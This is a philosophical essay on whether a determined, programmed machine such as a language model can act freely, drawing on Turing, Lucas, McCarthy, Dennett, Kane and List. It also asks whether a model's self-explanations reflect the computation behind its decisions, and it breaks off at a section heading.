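# Can a programmed machine act freely, and do its stated reasons show why it acted?

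## What is being asked when we ask whether a programmed machine acts freely?

Philosophers have long asked whether people can act freely if earlier events settle everything they do. Computers make the problem more concrete because their builders know that a computer's program and inputs settle what it does. The British mathematician Alan Turing, who had worked out the theory of the programmable computer in the 1930s, raised the problem in a May 1951 BBC radio talk, *Can Digital Computers Think?*. Many programs now give fluent answers when asked why they made a decision, but it is unclear whether those answers show what produced the decision.

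### Turing's dilemma

Turing reached the question of machine free will through an argument about imitation. A digital computer is universal, meaning that with the right program and enough storage it can reproduce the output of any other calculating machine. If the brain is such a machine, a suitably programmed computer could behave like a brain. Turing granted that this assumes a good deal, including that a brain's behaviour can in principle be calculated and that somebody could build a large enough computer (he guessed at least a hundred times the size of the Manchester machine then in use). If the argument holds, it creates a conflict, because behaving like a brain seems to involve free will, but the behaviour of a programmed computer "is completely determined".

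Turing considered two possible answers. The first is that people's feeling of freedom is an illusion, in which case people have no freedom that the machine lacks. The second is that people are free but nothing in their behaviour shows it, so a machine could copy that behaviour perfectly and still be "a mere sham". Turing did not know how anyone could decide between these, and turned to how a machine could be made to appear free, for instance by adding a random element such as a roulette wheel.

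A third option is that people are free, that their freedom shows in how they behave, and that all of this is consistent with their being determined. The philosopher Diane Proudfoot argues that Turing held a view of this kind. He called intelligence an "emotional" concept, meaning that whether a thing counts as intelligent depends partly on how observers respond to it, roughly as an object's being red depends on how it looks to normal viewers in normal light. Proudfoot extends this idea to free will, which Turing did not do, so her reading is somewhat speculative. But it fits one detail of the talk. Turing applied the word "sham" only to the second way out, and never said that a determined machine's freedom must be a sham.

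Turing also answered an older objection. In 1843, Ada Lovelace wrote that the Analytical Engine, Charles Babbage's design for a mechanical computer, had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could do "whatever we know how to order it to perform". Turing agreed that a machine does only what its orders require, since anything else would be a fault. But he denied that the people giving the orders must know what will result, just as someone can grow a plant from seed without understanding germination. If a program did something interesting that nobody had anticipated, Turing was inclined to say that the machine had originated it. A year earlier, in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) had traced the opposite view to the false assumption that whoever grasps a fact grasps all of its consequences at once.

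A program's ability to surprise its programmer seems a good reply to the claim that the programmer has done all the thinking in advance, but a much weaker reply to determinism. Surprise depends on what the observer has worked out, and the same program would not surprise someone who had done the whole calculation. Its behavior may be fully determined even when it surprises the programmer.

### Hand-written and trained programs

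The comparison with a seed suits today's programs better than those of 1951. In Turing's day a mathematician planned the whole procedure, and one could point to the line of the program responsible for each step. Much of the later work in artificial intelligence followed this pattern. *Can AI systems have free will?* (List, 2025) describes it as the explicit processing of symbols with tools from logic. The paper contrasts it with the neural networks that now dominate, whose parts cannot be interpreted as readily.

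A neural network's behaviour comes from a training procedure rather than from instructions written line by line. People write the procedure, which adjusts a very large set of numbers until the network's outputs fit a body of examples. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes the strategies a network learns in training as "inscrutable" even to its developers. A trained network is still a programmed system in the sense that matters here, because its numbers and its input together determine what it computes.

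A language model is a network trained to continue text. It works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it turns the text so far into a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. If token *i* has score *z*ᵢ, its probability is

*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ / *T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ / *T*)

where *T*, the "temperature", is a setting that the operator chooses. Suppose the text so far is "It looks like rain, so take your", and only three continuations are in play: "umbrella" with a score of 2, "coat" with 1 and "boots" with 0. At a temperature of 1 their probabilities are about 67, 24 and 9 percent. At a temperature of 0.5 "umbrella" rises to about 87 percent. The program then either takes the likeliest token or draws one at random according to the probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the calculation on the longer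 text. Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, lists several variants, such as drawing only from the few likeliest tokens. If the program always takes the likeliest token, the model is as determined as anything Turing had in mind. If it draws, chance enters at the draw and nowhere else.

Each new token becomes part of the input for the next step, so text that a model writes before its answer can influence the answer. Developers therefore train models to write out their reasoning first. Researchers can record or alter the numbers inside the network while it runs. Anthropic's researchers did so while Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model, completed a two-line poem whose first line ended in "grab it". They found that a representation of the word "rabbit" was active before the second line began. When they suppressed it, the model wrote a different line, ending in "habit". So a system that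 produces its output one word at a time can still plan ahead.

### Determinism and the positions on free will

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism* defines determinism roughly as the idea that, given the way things are at one time, natural law fixes the way things go thereafter. Determinism does not imply predictability, though people often confuse the two. A fully determined system can be so sensitive to small differences that no finite observer could forecast its behavior. Determinism also differs from fatalism, the idea that certain events will happen whatever anyone does. A chess program's move is determined, but it results from the program's search through possible moves, and a different search would have given a different move.

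Determinism is a claim about the whole world, and physicists have not settled whether it is true. But a computer program can be determined, given its inputs, even if the universe is not, because engineers build digital circuits so that tiny physical fluctuations make no difference to the result. Someone who hopes that quantum physics leaves room for human freedom therefore cannot easily extend that hope to an ordinary computer.

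The same encyclopedia's *Free Will* (2002) describes free will as "a significant kind of control over one's actions". Philosophers disagree about whether this control is mainly the ability to do otherwise or the power to determine one's own actions, and determinism seems to threaten both. Incompatibilists hold that no determined action is free, and the encyclopedia's *Compatibilism* (2004) sets out their two main arguments. The first is that if the past and the laws of nature allow only one future, nobody could have acted otherwise. The second is that if conditions sufficient for an act existed before the agent did, the agent is not the ultimate source of the act. This second worry is unusually vivid for a programmed machine, since we can often name the people who wrote or trained it.

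Incompatibilists disagree about whether people act freely. Libertarians, in the sense used in this debate, think that they do and so that determinism is false. Hard determinists think that determinism is true and so that nobody acts freely.

Compatibilists hold that an action can be both determined and free. In the seventeenth century, Thomas Hobbes held that a person is free when they find "no stop" in doing what they have the will to do. This account is probably too simple, because a person who is hallucinating may do exactly what they want, with nothing in the way, and still not seem to act freely. Later compatibilists have therefore added conditions, and many require the agent to be reasons-responsive, meaning disposed to decide differently when the considerations for and against an action change.

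Scepticism about free will is the view that people lack it, at least in the sense that would make them deserve praise or blame simply for what they did. Hard determinism and hard incompatibilism are two routes to this view. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Skepticism About Moral Responsibility* (2018) names the philosopher Derk Pereboom as a leading defender of hard incompatibilism. Pereboom argues that causes beyond our control would take away this kind of freedom, and that the sort of chance found in nature would not restore it.

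An incompatibilist can conclude at once that a determined machine is not free. A sceptic can too, and will conclude the same about its programmer. A compatibilist thinks a determined machine could be free, depending on what else is true of it, and much of the recent dispute is about what else is required. List argues that an AI system would have free will if it were a goal-directed agent with alternatives to choose from and control over what it did. Keshet denies that language models have free will, but agrees that free will "does not depend on indeterminism per se". List and Keshet disagree about whether such systems have aims and reasons of their own.

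### Reasons and causes

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) distinguishes several senses of the word "reason". Suppose a woman picks up an umbrella on her way out. If it is going to rain, that fact is a normative reason, which means it counts in favour of taking the umbrella, whether or not she has heard the forecast. Her motivating reason is the consideration in light of which she took it. The two often coincide, as when she takes the umbrella because it is going to rain. But if she has heard nothing about the weather and is returning the umbrella to a colleague, the rain is still a normative reason for taking it but plays no part in her motivation.

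She may also be mistaken. If she read yesterday's forecast and the day stays dry, the supposed rain was her motivating reason, although there was no rain to favour what she did. The fact that she believed it would rain explains her action. Parfit gives the example of someone who jumps into a canal because of a false belief, without noticing that the canal is frozen. The jumper had no normative reason to jump and a strong one not to, and acted only on the false belief.

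Finally, the umbrella may hang beside her keys, so she picks up both from habit. The umbrella's position helps explain what she did, but it is a mere cause because she did not treat it as a reason for taking the umbrella. Every action has such causes, and hers also include the nerve signals that moved her arm.

The woman might know that rain is coming and also that the umbrella is her colleague's, regard both as reasons to take it, and act on only one of them. We could not tell which one from a list of her good reasons. In a well-known argument, the American philosopher Donald Davidson concluded that the reason she acted on must be the one that caused the action. If that is right, a statement of one's reasons is partly a claim about causes, and it can be false even when every reason it mentions is a good one.

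### Kinds of self-report

Researchers who study how programs account for their decisions work with several sorts of evidence, and it is easy to mistake one for another.

The most familiar kind of stated reason is an explanation that a person or program gives after a decision, when somebody asks about it. A language model produces this explanation by generating new text, with the earlier exchange as input. Nothing in this procedure guarantees that the explanation draws on the computation behind the decision. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) starts from this problem and examines whether further training could make such explanations describe the model's internal computation.

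Reasoning written before the decision, which researchers often call chain of thought, is closer to a person thinking aloud. It is more likely to affect the final answer, because the model computes that answer from text that includes the reasoning. Still, the answer may already be fixed before the model writes any reasoning. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) could often predict a model's answer from its internal state before the reasoning began.

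A record read off the mechanism is another kind of source, and is a self-report only in a loose sense. A hand-written program can keep a log of which rules it applied. A trained network keeps no such log in words, so researchers have to reconstruct one from its internal numbers. In Anthropic's study of mental arithmetic, Claude said it had added 36 and 59 by the schoolbook method of carrying the one, but the researchers' reconstruction showed two calculations running in parallel, one estimating the rough size of the sum and the other finding its last digit. Anthropic reports that its method captures only a fraction of the computation, even on short prompts, and that tracing a prompt of a few dozen words takes hours of human work.

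### Where the two questions meet

Questions about a machine's freedom and its stated reasons are connected because both concern acting for a reason. Some compatibilists hold that an agent acts freely only if it is responsive to reasons. Keshet likewise holds that a free agent acts for reasons, controls what it does and treats the result as its own doing. Pereboom, a sceptic about free will who rejects deserved blame, still thinks it legitimate to ask a wrongdoer "Why did you decide to do that?", because the answer can help to protect others and repair relations.

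We usually find out why people acted by asking them. We can't replay the woman's morning with a dry forecast to see whether she would have left the umbrella at home. A program is easier to test, because a researcher can run it again with one line of the input changed and see whether the decision changes. If the decision depends on a consideration that the program's explanation leaves out, the explanation has failed as a guide to the program's reasons, though the program may still have responded properly to reasons.

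## Can a machine whose every step is determined have real alternatives?

Changing one line of a program's input may change its decision. If a researcher reruns a determined program without changing anything, it makes the same decision every time, so it seems never to have had an alternative.

### The case against alternatives

The American philosopher Peter van Inwagen gave the best-known argument for this sort of conclusion, though it concerns people rather than machines. Philosophers call it the consequence argument. A short version appears in *Dennett and Taylor's Alleged Refutation of the Consequence Argument*, and in premises it runs roughly as follows:

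1. If determinism is true, the remote past and the laws of nature together entail everything that anyone does.
2. The remote past is not up to us.
3. The laws of nature are not up to us.
4. So, if determinism is true, what we do is not up to us.

The conclusion depends on a rule that extends our lack of choice about the premises to the act. If nobody can stop the tide coming in, and nobody can change the fact that an incoming tide covers the rocks, then it seems nobody can keep the rocks dry. Let N(*p*) mean that *p* is true and nobody has any choice about it. The rule is that N(*p*) and N(if *p* then *q*) imply N(*q*). Now let *P* be the remote past, *L* the laws and *A* some act. If determinism is true, it is a matter of logic that if *P*, then if *L* then *A*, and nobody has a choice about matters of logic. Since N(*P*), the rule gives N(if *L* then *A*). Since N(*L*), the rule then gives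 N(*A*).

The argument carries over to a programmed machine. The program takes the place of the laws, and the starting state and input take the place of the past. One difference is that somebody other than the machine could have changed the program, whereas nobody can change a law of nature. Even when a program rewrites itself, its earlier version and its inputs determine the changes.

In *Minds, Machines and Gödel*, the Oxford philosopher Lucas (1961) argued that a machine, given its construction and the stimuli it receives, must act in one specific way, and "there is no possibility of its acting on its own". He did not apply this to people, because he thought a theorem of the logician Kurt Gödel showed that minds are not machines. Gödel proved that any consistent formal system strong enough for simple arithmetic leaves some true formulas unprovable. According to Lucas, every machine corresponds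 to such a system, so for every machine there is a formula that it cannot prove but that a person can see is true.

The weak point is the claim that a person can see that the formula is true. It is true only if the system is consistent, and it is far from clear that a person could always tell whether a very complicated system is. Lucas replies that a mind may reasonably assert its own consistency, which seems too little to support so large a conclusion. He also allows that a complicated enough construction of valves and relays might become unpredictable and begin to have "a mind of its own", but says that it would then no longer be a machine in his sense. So his denial that machines act on their own depends partly on how he defines "machine", and it does not rule out an artificial thing that acts on its own.

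Almost 60 percent of the philosophers in a survey that List cites were compatibilists, and all compatibilists have to reject some step of the consequence argument. One way is to deny that freedom requires alternatives. Martin Luther, asked to renounce his criticism of the Church, is supposed to have said "Here I stand; I can do no other". The philosopher Daniel Dennett used the case to argue that a person can act freely without being able to do otherwise. List thinks that Luther did have an alternative and rejected it because it would have meant abandoning his values. Like List, other compatibilists accept that freedom requires alternatives and look for them inside the determined system.

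### How a determined system can have options

In one ordinary sense, a chess program has options. It lists the moves the rules allow, works out where each might lead and plays the one that scores best. The AI researcher David McAllester wrote in a reply on the blog Computational Complexity (2005) that when he has not yet decided between two options, his situation seems to him no different from that of a chess computer that has not finished its calculation.

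*Simple Deterministic Free Will* (McCarthy, 2005) turns a similar idea into a small formal theory that splits a decision into two parts. The first lists the available actions and works out the result of each. The second picks the action whose result the system prefers, and the system does it. Both parts are determined, but the first uses what McCarthy calls a nondeterministic theory, which gives the result of each action without specifying which action will occur.

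The theory uses the notation of the situation calculus, a logical language for reasoning about actions. Result(*a*, *s*) is the situation that follows if the agent does action *a* in situation *s*. With two actions to choose from, the second part of the mechanism is this formula:

Choose(*actor*, *a*₁, *a*₂, *s*) = *a*₁ if Prefers(*actor*, Result(*a*₁, *s*), Result(*a*₂, *s*)), otherwise *a*₂

A further formula connects the choice to what happens. It asserts that the actor does whatever Choose picks:

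Occurs(Does(*actor*, Choose(*actor*, *a*₁, *a*₂, *s*)), *s*)

McCarthy applies this to a character called greedy John. In situation S₀, John can do A₁, which leads to S₁, where he has 2 million dollars, or A₂, which leads to S₂, where he has 1 million. John prefers any situation in which he is richer, so Prefers(John, S₁, S₂) is true. Choose therefore picks A₁, and it follows that John does A₁. If we swapped the two sums, John would do A₂. If we made them equal, he would prefer neither situation, and Choose would pick A₂ under its "otherwise" clause, so his action is determined even in a tie.

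A₂ is John's alternative because his calculation includes it and assigns it a result, and that result affects what he does. This is consistent with determinism because John compares approximate situations rather than complete states of the world. McCarthy stresses that an agent works with such approximations. A complete description of S₀ would include John's greed and his way of deciding, and so would rule out A₂. John's list of options leaves those things out, so it can contain both actions.

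Under McCarthy's theory, much of what animals and people do is not an exercise of free will. A blink reflex protects the eye, but the animal has not compared blinking with not blinking. An animal would be exercising free will if it weighed the advantages of going through some bushes against the danger to its eyes. Practice often replaces comparison with an automatic reaction, so an experienced driver may brake with less free will, in this sense, than a learner.

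McCarthy proposed an experiment to help determine whether apes compare consequences, which is a question about how they work inside. An ape moves a lever left or right, which knocks a prize off a shelf. Six baffles then deflect the prize either to that ape or to a rival. The baffles can be arranged in 64 ways, and the ape can see how they are set. If an ape trained on 32 arrangements could handle the other 32 without further trial and error, we could reasonably conclude that the ape foresees where the prize will go. An ape that had only memorised the right response to each training arrangement would fail on the new ones.

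McCarthy (2000) defined what a part of a determined system "can" do, including things it will not do. He models the world as connected parts that send each other signals. To find out what one part can do, we replace its outgoing signals with others. The part can produce a certain condition if some sequence of replacement signals would produce it, even if the part will actually send different ones.

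One of McCarthy's examples has three parts, each with a number that starts at 0. At each step, the second part adds to its number the signal from the first part and twice the signal from the third. At the start, the first part sends 2 and the third sends 0, so the second part's number goes from 0 to 2. It can never decrease, so it is never 1. If the first part had sent 1, the second would have gone to 1. In McCarthy's terms, the first part can put the second in state 1 but won't. The third part cannot, because the first part sends 2, which takes the second to at least 2 whatever the third sends.

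An incompatibilist will ask what entitles us to replace the first part's signal, since the part sends 2 because of the state it is in. McCarthy concedes that the answers depend on where we make the cut. If we cut at a person's joints, the person can jump over a building, since some sequence of joint movements would achieve it. If we cut where nerve signals reach the muscles, the person can't, because no signals would make the muscles strong enough. McCarthy concludes that there is no single best notion of "can". He is probably right, but this does not tell us which notion free will requires. An incompatibilist could agree that John can take the smaller sum in all of these senses and still deny that he can in the sense required for free will.

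Still, these modest senses of "can" capture a freedom that people care about a great deal. McCarthy points out that East Germany denied its citizens choices about such things as where to travel and what to read, not the kind of free will that some people hope to get from quantum mechanics. In a later paper, he suggests that one situation is at least as free as another if a person in the first could achieve with a single action anything they could achieve with a single action in the second. By this measure, a person can gain or lose freedom in a fully determined world.

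### Could the losing chess program have castled?

Taylor and Dennett (2010), in *Who's Still Afraid of Determinism?*, offer a more general account of "could". They discuss an example from the philosopher J. L. Austin, who misses a very short putt and insists that he could have holed it. Austin says he is talking about conditions "as they precisely were", not claiming that he would have holed it in different conditions.

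Taylor and Dennett analyse claims like "Austin could have holed the putt" using possible worlds, which are complete ways that things might be. The claim is true if Austin holes the putt in at least one world in some set X. If X is very wide, it will include worlds in which years of lessons have made Austin a champion, and then even a hopeless golfer could have holed the putt. If X contains only worlds exactly like ours until the moment of the putt, determinism ensures that Austin misses in all of them. Taylor and Dennett think X should contain worlds very similar to ours, and they see no good reason to require that the worlds be identical.

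*Who's Still Afraid of Determinism?* (2010), a Philosophical Disquisitions blog post about the paper, calls these the broad and narrow readings of "could". Austin himself seems to need the broad one. He says that further experiments may confirm that he could have holed the putt, but no later putt will reproduce the original conditions exactly.

Taylor and Dennett's main example is a pair of chess programs that play each other many times on one computer. The programs vary their games by using pseudo-random numbers, which look random but come from a fixed calculation. The whole series is still determined. In a passage quoted in The Information Philosopher's *Who's Afraid of Indeterminism?*, Taylor and Dennett write that if someone restarted the computer, "exactly the same variegated series of games would spin out".

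Suppose that one program loses a game in which castling, a move that tucks the king away behind its pawns, would have saved it. On the narrow reading, the program could not have castled, because the same position, program and pseudo-random number always produce the same move. But on that reading, neither program could ever have made a move it didn't make, and the losing program was no more able to castle than one whose author had forgotten to include castling.

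On the broad reading, we look at what the program does when circumstances vary slightly. We might change the pseudo-random number it receives, or move an unimportant pawn on the far side of the board. If the program castles in many of these games, it could have castled in the original one, and its failure to castle was something like bad luck. If it never castles in such positions, perhaps because its search always stops one move too soon to detect the danger, it has a defect that its programmer will want to fix. A tester has to look at a range of cases like this to find out what a program can do, and it makes no difference to the test that each case is determined.

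Determinism can also seem to take away a program's role in causing what happens. As Philosophical Disquisitions explains, Taylor and Dennett answer this by separating whether an earlier state was enough to produce an event from whether the event would have happened without it. The state of the universe just after the big bang may have been enough to bring about President Kennedy's assassination. But Kennedy might also have been assassinated if that state had been slightly different, so it explains his death poorly. In the same way, the computer's state when the series began was enough to produce the loss in some later game, but the program's shallow search may explain the loss much better.

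A reader of the blog objected that the broad reading changes the subject. The reader compared saying that the program castles when it receives a different number to saying that Austin would have holed the putt if the grass had lain at a different angle, which Austin had said he did not mean. Philosophical Disquisitions replied that Taylor and Dennett are concerned with the kind of possibility that matters in practical and moral life. This seems right when we want to know how good a golfer or a program is. It is less satisfying when we want to know whether to blame someone for a particular act, because they faced only one set of circumstances when they acted.

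The broad reading also does not refute the consequence argument, because the argument's defenders can say that they mean something else by "could". Taylor and Dennett claim in an appendix that the argument relies on an invalid rule of inference, but *Dennett and Taylor's Alleged Refutation of the Consequence Argument* maintains that their criticism does not apply to a better and more standard version. Bondi Knowles, in *Free Will and Modal Responsibility*, thinks that compatibilists are still in a strong position because what counts as possible depends on context. For example, a pianist with no piano in the room can play a sonata in one sense but not in another. Incompatibilists prefer an "all-in" sense of possibility, which holds all the circumstances fixed. Bondi Knowles rejects the assumption that the compatibilist's senses are any less categorical than this one. If that is correct, incompatibilists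 need a further argument that freedom depends on their sense in particular.

### Determined in detail, open at the level of agency

The broad reading leaves it unclear how far we may vary the circumstances. List (2012), in *Free will, determinism, and the possibility of doing otherwise*, notes that this reading can seem ad hoc and proposes a more systematic one. On his proposal, when we ask what an agent can do, we should hold fixed the features of the agent and its surroundings that are included in our best theory of agency, and let the finer physical details vary.

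List argues that determinism is a claim only about what is physically possible. It shows that an agent has only one possible action only if we also assume that a single physical future leaves the agent only one course of action. List rejects this assumption because many slightly different physical states can give rise to the same psychological state. The psychological state still depends entirely on the physical one, so it cannot change unless something physical changes too.

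Suppose, as a toy example, that a robot has four detailed states, and that state 1 always leads to 2, 2 to 3, 3 to 4 and 4 back to 1. The robot is indoors in states 1 and 2 and outdoors in states 3 and 4. It has four possible histories, one for each starting state.

| Starting state | Moment 1 | Moment 2 | Moment 3 | Moment 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | indoors | indoors | outdoors | outdoors |
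| 2 | indoors | outdoors | outdoors | indoors |
| 3 | outdoors | outdoors | indoors | indoors |
| 4 | outdoors | indoors | indoors | outdoors |

Each detailed state has exactly one successor, so the detailed states are fully determined. But if we describe the robot only as indoors at moment 1, it may be indoors or outdoors at moment 2. What happens next is therefore open at the larger scale, even though it is determined at the smaller one. In List's terms, an action is possible for an agent if the agent does it in at least one history that, described at the larger scale, matches the actual one up to the present.

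The toy case also shows that this kind of openness is limited. A robot that has been indoors at both of the first two moments must now be in state 2, so it has to go out next. Because List holds the whole larger-scale history fixed, the robot has no alternatives left after one step. More generally, a determined system that receives no outside input cannot have more larger-scale histories than detailed starting states. A brain or a large neural network has vastly more than four of these states and keeps receiving new input, so it may never run out of alternatives. But it is not obvious that it will always have them when it is making a choice.

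Greedy John raises a related difficulty. The description of John's preferences and options is already at the level of agency, and together with the Choose formula it settles what he will do. If this were the best theory of John, his future would not branch even at that level. List could perhaps treat John as he treats Luther, and say that the smaller sum was open to John but that he had a decisive reason to reject it. But then the argument seems to rest much more on John having several options in decision theory than on any branching of his histories.

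An obvious objection is that we say the robot might stay in or go out only because we haven't checked whether it is in state 1 or state 2. List reasonably replies that the table is correct whatever anybody knows, and that someone who knew the robot's exact state could still see that being indoors is sometimes followed by staying in and sometimes by going out. He also holds that we should take our best scientific theories at face value when we ask what is possible. In a later paper on AI, he adds that explaining behaviour by beliefs and goals presupposes that agents have several options. Options would then be as real as beliefs and goals.

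But the objection can be stated without mentioning ignorance. Whenever the robot is indoors, it is in either state 1 or state 2. If it is in state 1, the history in which it goes out next requires it to be in state 2 instead, and it's hard to see how that history gives a robot in state 1 an alternative. One can also restate the consequence argument so that it moves from the physical level to the level of agents. Nobody has a choice about the physical past or the laws, these fix the physical state at the time of the action, and that state fixes which action it is. List accepts the last step, because he agrees that the facts about agents depend entirely on the physical facts.

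Several critics have raised versions of this worry. Gebharter (2019), in *Free will as a higher-level phenomenon*, builds a simple probabilistic model from assumptions that List's approach is committed to. In this model, determinism at the physical level does rule out doing otherwise at the level of agency. *Compatibilist Libertarianism* uses an imaginary "atomic slit case" to show that physical details can bear on what an agent is able to do. Older compatibilist replies to the consequence argument denied that the past or the laws are fixed in the relevant sense, which *No Easy Compatibilism* says many philosophers find too much to accept. List hopes to avoid that denial. I think he has shown that agents can have alternatives on one respectable understanding of the word, but not that incompatibilists must accept that understanding.

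Another objection is that the argument implies that the weather has alternatives too. A forecaster's map of pressures and temperatures is compatible with many arrangements of air molecules, some of which may lead to rain tomorrow and others to sunshine. List agrees that a system can be determined in its details and open at a larger scale whether or not it is an agent. But he attributes alternatives for choice only to systems that we explain best as agents choosing between options, and we gain nothing by describing a storm as deciding whether to rain. This requirement excludes the weather, but it means that openness is at most one part of having a choice and that much depends on being an agent. It also explains why List, unlike McCarthy, does not attribute free will to a simple chess computer, since we can explain its moves well without treating it as an agent.

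### Would chance help?

One possible response to the problem of determinism is to add chance. Turing suggested a roulette wheel, though only to make a machine appear free. Lucas considered a machine that decides between alternatives by counting how many radium atoms in a container have decayed in the past half-minute. He pointed out that its designer could restrict the random choice to acceptable moves. For example, a machine doing algebra may add the same random number to both sides of an equation, but not a different one to each.

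Language models use chance in a similarly confined way. In the earlier example, the model gave "umbrella" a probability of about 67 percent, "coat" 24 and "boots" 9. To draw a word, the software can generate a number between 0 and 1 and choose "umbrella" if the number is below 0.67, "coat" if it is between 0.67 and 0.91, and "boots" if it is higher. Normally the number is pseudo-random, so the draw introduces no indeterminism. The same starting value gives the same text again, provided that the rest of the arithmetic is also the same.

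An engineer could replace the pseudo-random numbers with real chance, for instance by connecting the computer to a Geiger counter. The model would then have more than one possible next word, even given its complete state. But it would have no more control over which word came out. The network does the same calculation whether the draw is 0.5 or 0.7, and nothing about the network explains why the result was "coat" on one occasion and "umbrella" on another. The network controls the probabilities, just as it did with pseudo-random numbers.

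The same argument applies to people. Philosophical Disquisitions asks us to imagine a person who really could have acted differently in precisely the same conditions. Those conditions include the person's character and psychology, so the difference could not come from either. It would have to come from something that seems irrelevant to whether the person was responsible.

Chance looks more useful if it comes earlier in the process. In a 1978 paper, Dennett considered a model in which chance influences which considerations occur to a person, who then evaluates them and decides. A program that drafted ten answers at random and chose the best by a fixed standard would work similarly. In both cases, chance varies the options and evaluation controls the choice. But in a passage quoted by The Information Philosopher, Dennett asked whether the chance needs to be real. A person might deliberate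 just as well if what occurred to them depended on some arbitrary fact, such as what they had eaten for breakfast.

The Information Philosopher, a website that defends a role for indeterminism, replies that real chance differs from pseudo-randomness in important ways. A sufficiently powerful computer could work out the rule behind a pseudo-random sequence, which makes such sequences less safe for encryption. And if quantum events happen by chance, the beginning of the universe did not already settle what we do today. These differences are real, but they may give a person no extra control over their decisions, and the objection is that this control is missing.

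The American philosopher Robert Kane developed the best-known libertarian reply. In a passage that Taylor and Dennett quote, he describes free will as the power to be "the ultimate creators ... and sustainers of their own ends and purposes". He thought that a person's character could determine most of what they do, and that those actions could still be free if the person had helped to form that character through earlier undetermined choices. Kane called these choices self-forming actions and said they occur when a person is torn between two courses.

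In Kane's example, a businesswoman on her way to an important meeting sees someone being attacked in an alley. She wants both to stop and help and to get to her meeting. Kane suggests that she is making two efforts at once, each hindering the other, and that this conflict makes it undetermined which will succeed. Whichever does, she will have done something she was trying to do, for her own reasons. Chance is an obstacle to her efforts and does not replace them. Similarly, if someone tries to smash a glass table with their arm, it may be a matter of chance whether the glass breaks, but if it does, that person broke it.

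This is a good answer to the claim that an undetermined action is nobody's doing. It also fits the point in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arguments for Incompatibilism* that an event can have a cause even if nothing determined that it would happen. But it does not fully answer the objection about control. Both efforts were the woman's own, and they would have been the same whichever succeeded, so nothing about her seems to explain why she helped rather than walked on.

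Kane's account gives little support to the idea that random draws make language models free. The draw comes from a separate routine, not from a struggle between two efforts by the model, and an engineer could replace that routine or use it in a different program. A machine in which two goal-seeking processes competed, and physical noise affected which one won, would be closer to what Kane had in mind. Even so, *Two Intuitions about Free Will* (List and Rabinowicz, 2014) reports a widespread view that free choices must be intentionally endorsed by the agent, "not just indeterministically picked", and a random draw does not provide that endorsement.

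### Being predictable

Unpredictability is a doubtful mark of freedom because, like surprise, it depends on what the observer can work out. McCarthy imagines three observers of a chess program. Martians with superhuman powers work out its next move by following the electronics. Somebody less powerful gets the same answer by running the program on a second computer. An ordinary chess player can rule out the obviously disastrous moves but can't tell which of two others the program will make. The program is the same in each case, so it would be strange if its freedom depended on who was watching. This counts against Lucas's view that a machine would begin to have a mind of its own once it was no longer entirely predictable and docile, so long as what it did was intelligent and not just random.

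A determined system can be impossible to predict correctly if the predictor has to tell it the prediction. For example, a simple program can read a forecast of its next output, either 0 or 1, and print the other number. The program is completely determined, and nobody would call it free just because every forecast it reads turns out to be wrong.

Being predictable does not make an agent unfree either. List dislikes alcoholic drinks and always orders something else in restaurants. His friends can predict this because they know his reasons, but he still has a choice each time. If they could no longer predict his order, they would have little reason to think he had become freer, and they might wonder whether something was wrong with him.

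Some predictions do give us reason to doubt that a person has real alternatives. A compulsive gambler's friends may predict the next visit to the casino as confidently as List's friends predict what he will order. But List would presumably order wine if someone gave him a good enough reason, while the gambler may go to the casino no matter what reasons there are to stay away.

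## What must a machine have before its choices count as its own?

List starts from cases in which we distinguish free acts from other acts. A judge treats a planned crime as the criminal's own free act, but not harm done while sleepwalking. Compulsive gambling raises a similar question. Nobody forces the gambler to go to the casino, and in a legitimate sense the gambler could have stayed at home. If we still hesitate to call the visit a free choice, it is because of what caused it. List thinks an account of free will should explain such distinctions, and that we should apply the same account to machines as to people.

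### List's three conditions

On List's account, which he says may need some fine-tuning, something has free will if and only if it meets three conditions:

1. Intentional agency: it acts in pursuit of goals, on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires.
2. Alternative possibilities: there are different courses of action that it could take.
3. Causal control: its beliefs, desires and intentions are what make the difference to how it acts.

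List looks for a machine's alternatives at the level of its beliefs and goals, so he does not think determinism in its circuits removes them.

For the first condition, List defines a belief as a representation of what things are like, and a desire as a representation of a state to bring about, or a ranking of such states. Neither definition requires feelings. A critic may object that language models give inconsistent answers when a question is reworded, which suggests that they have no stable beliefs. List replies by drawing on the philosophers Levinstein and Herrmann, who argue that a system trained only to predict text may come to have beliefs as a by-product, because representing the world accurately helps it predict. List also cites Gurnee and Tegmark, who found units inside language models that reliably encode places and dates. This is good evidence that the models contain the information,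 but information that never affects what a system does would contribute little to its agency, so a lot depends on the third condition.

List explains causal control with two counterfactuals, which are claims about what would have happened if things had been different. A mental state is the difference-making cause of an action if both of these are true:

1. If the agent had not been in that state, it would not have performed the action.
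2. If the agent had been in that state in other, similar circumstances, it would also have performed the action.

List gives the example of a committee member who raises an arm to vote "yes". The member would not have raised it without intending to vote "yes", and would still have raised it with that intention if the meeting had been slightly different.

We can try the same test on a machine. Suppose a program is playing Minecraft, a video game in which players dig up materials and build things with them. Its goal is to get iron, and it digs into a hillside instead of walking to some sheep. To check the first counterfactual, we change only the goal, from getting iron to getting food. If the program now walks to the sheep, the first counterfactual is true. To check the second, we restore the original goal and vary some details, perhaps by starting the program a few paces to the left or making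 it rain. If it still digs, the second is true too, and we can say that it dug because it had the goal of getting iron.

The exact pattern of electrical charges in the computer passes only the second part of this test. The same pattern would lead to the same action, but the program would still have dug if the pattern had been slightly different, as it is when the game shows rain. The pattern includes far too much detail to show what the digging depended on. List makes the same point about people, whose votes we explain by their intentions rather than by the precise states of their brains.

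The program might instead dig no matter what goal we gave it, perhaps because the players in its training data nearly always dug when they reached a hill. Its goal would then make no difference to whether it dug, so it would lack control over the digging in List's sense, however sensible the digging looked.

List attributes free will to the whole system and not to the computer that runs it, much as we attribute free will to a person and not to their brain. So it doesn't seem to matter whether the system's goal is a pattern inside a neural network or text that the software stores outside the network and feeds back in.

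### The intentional stance as evidence

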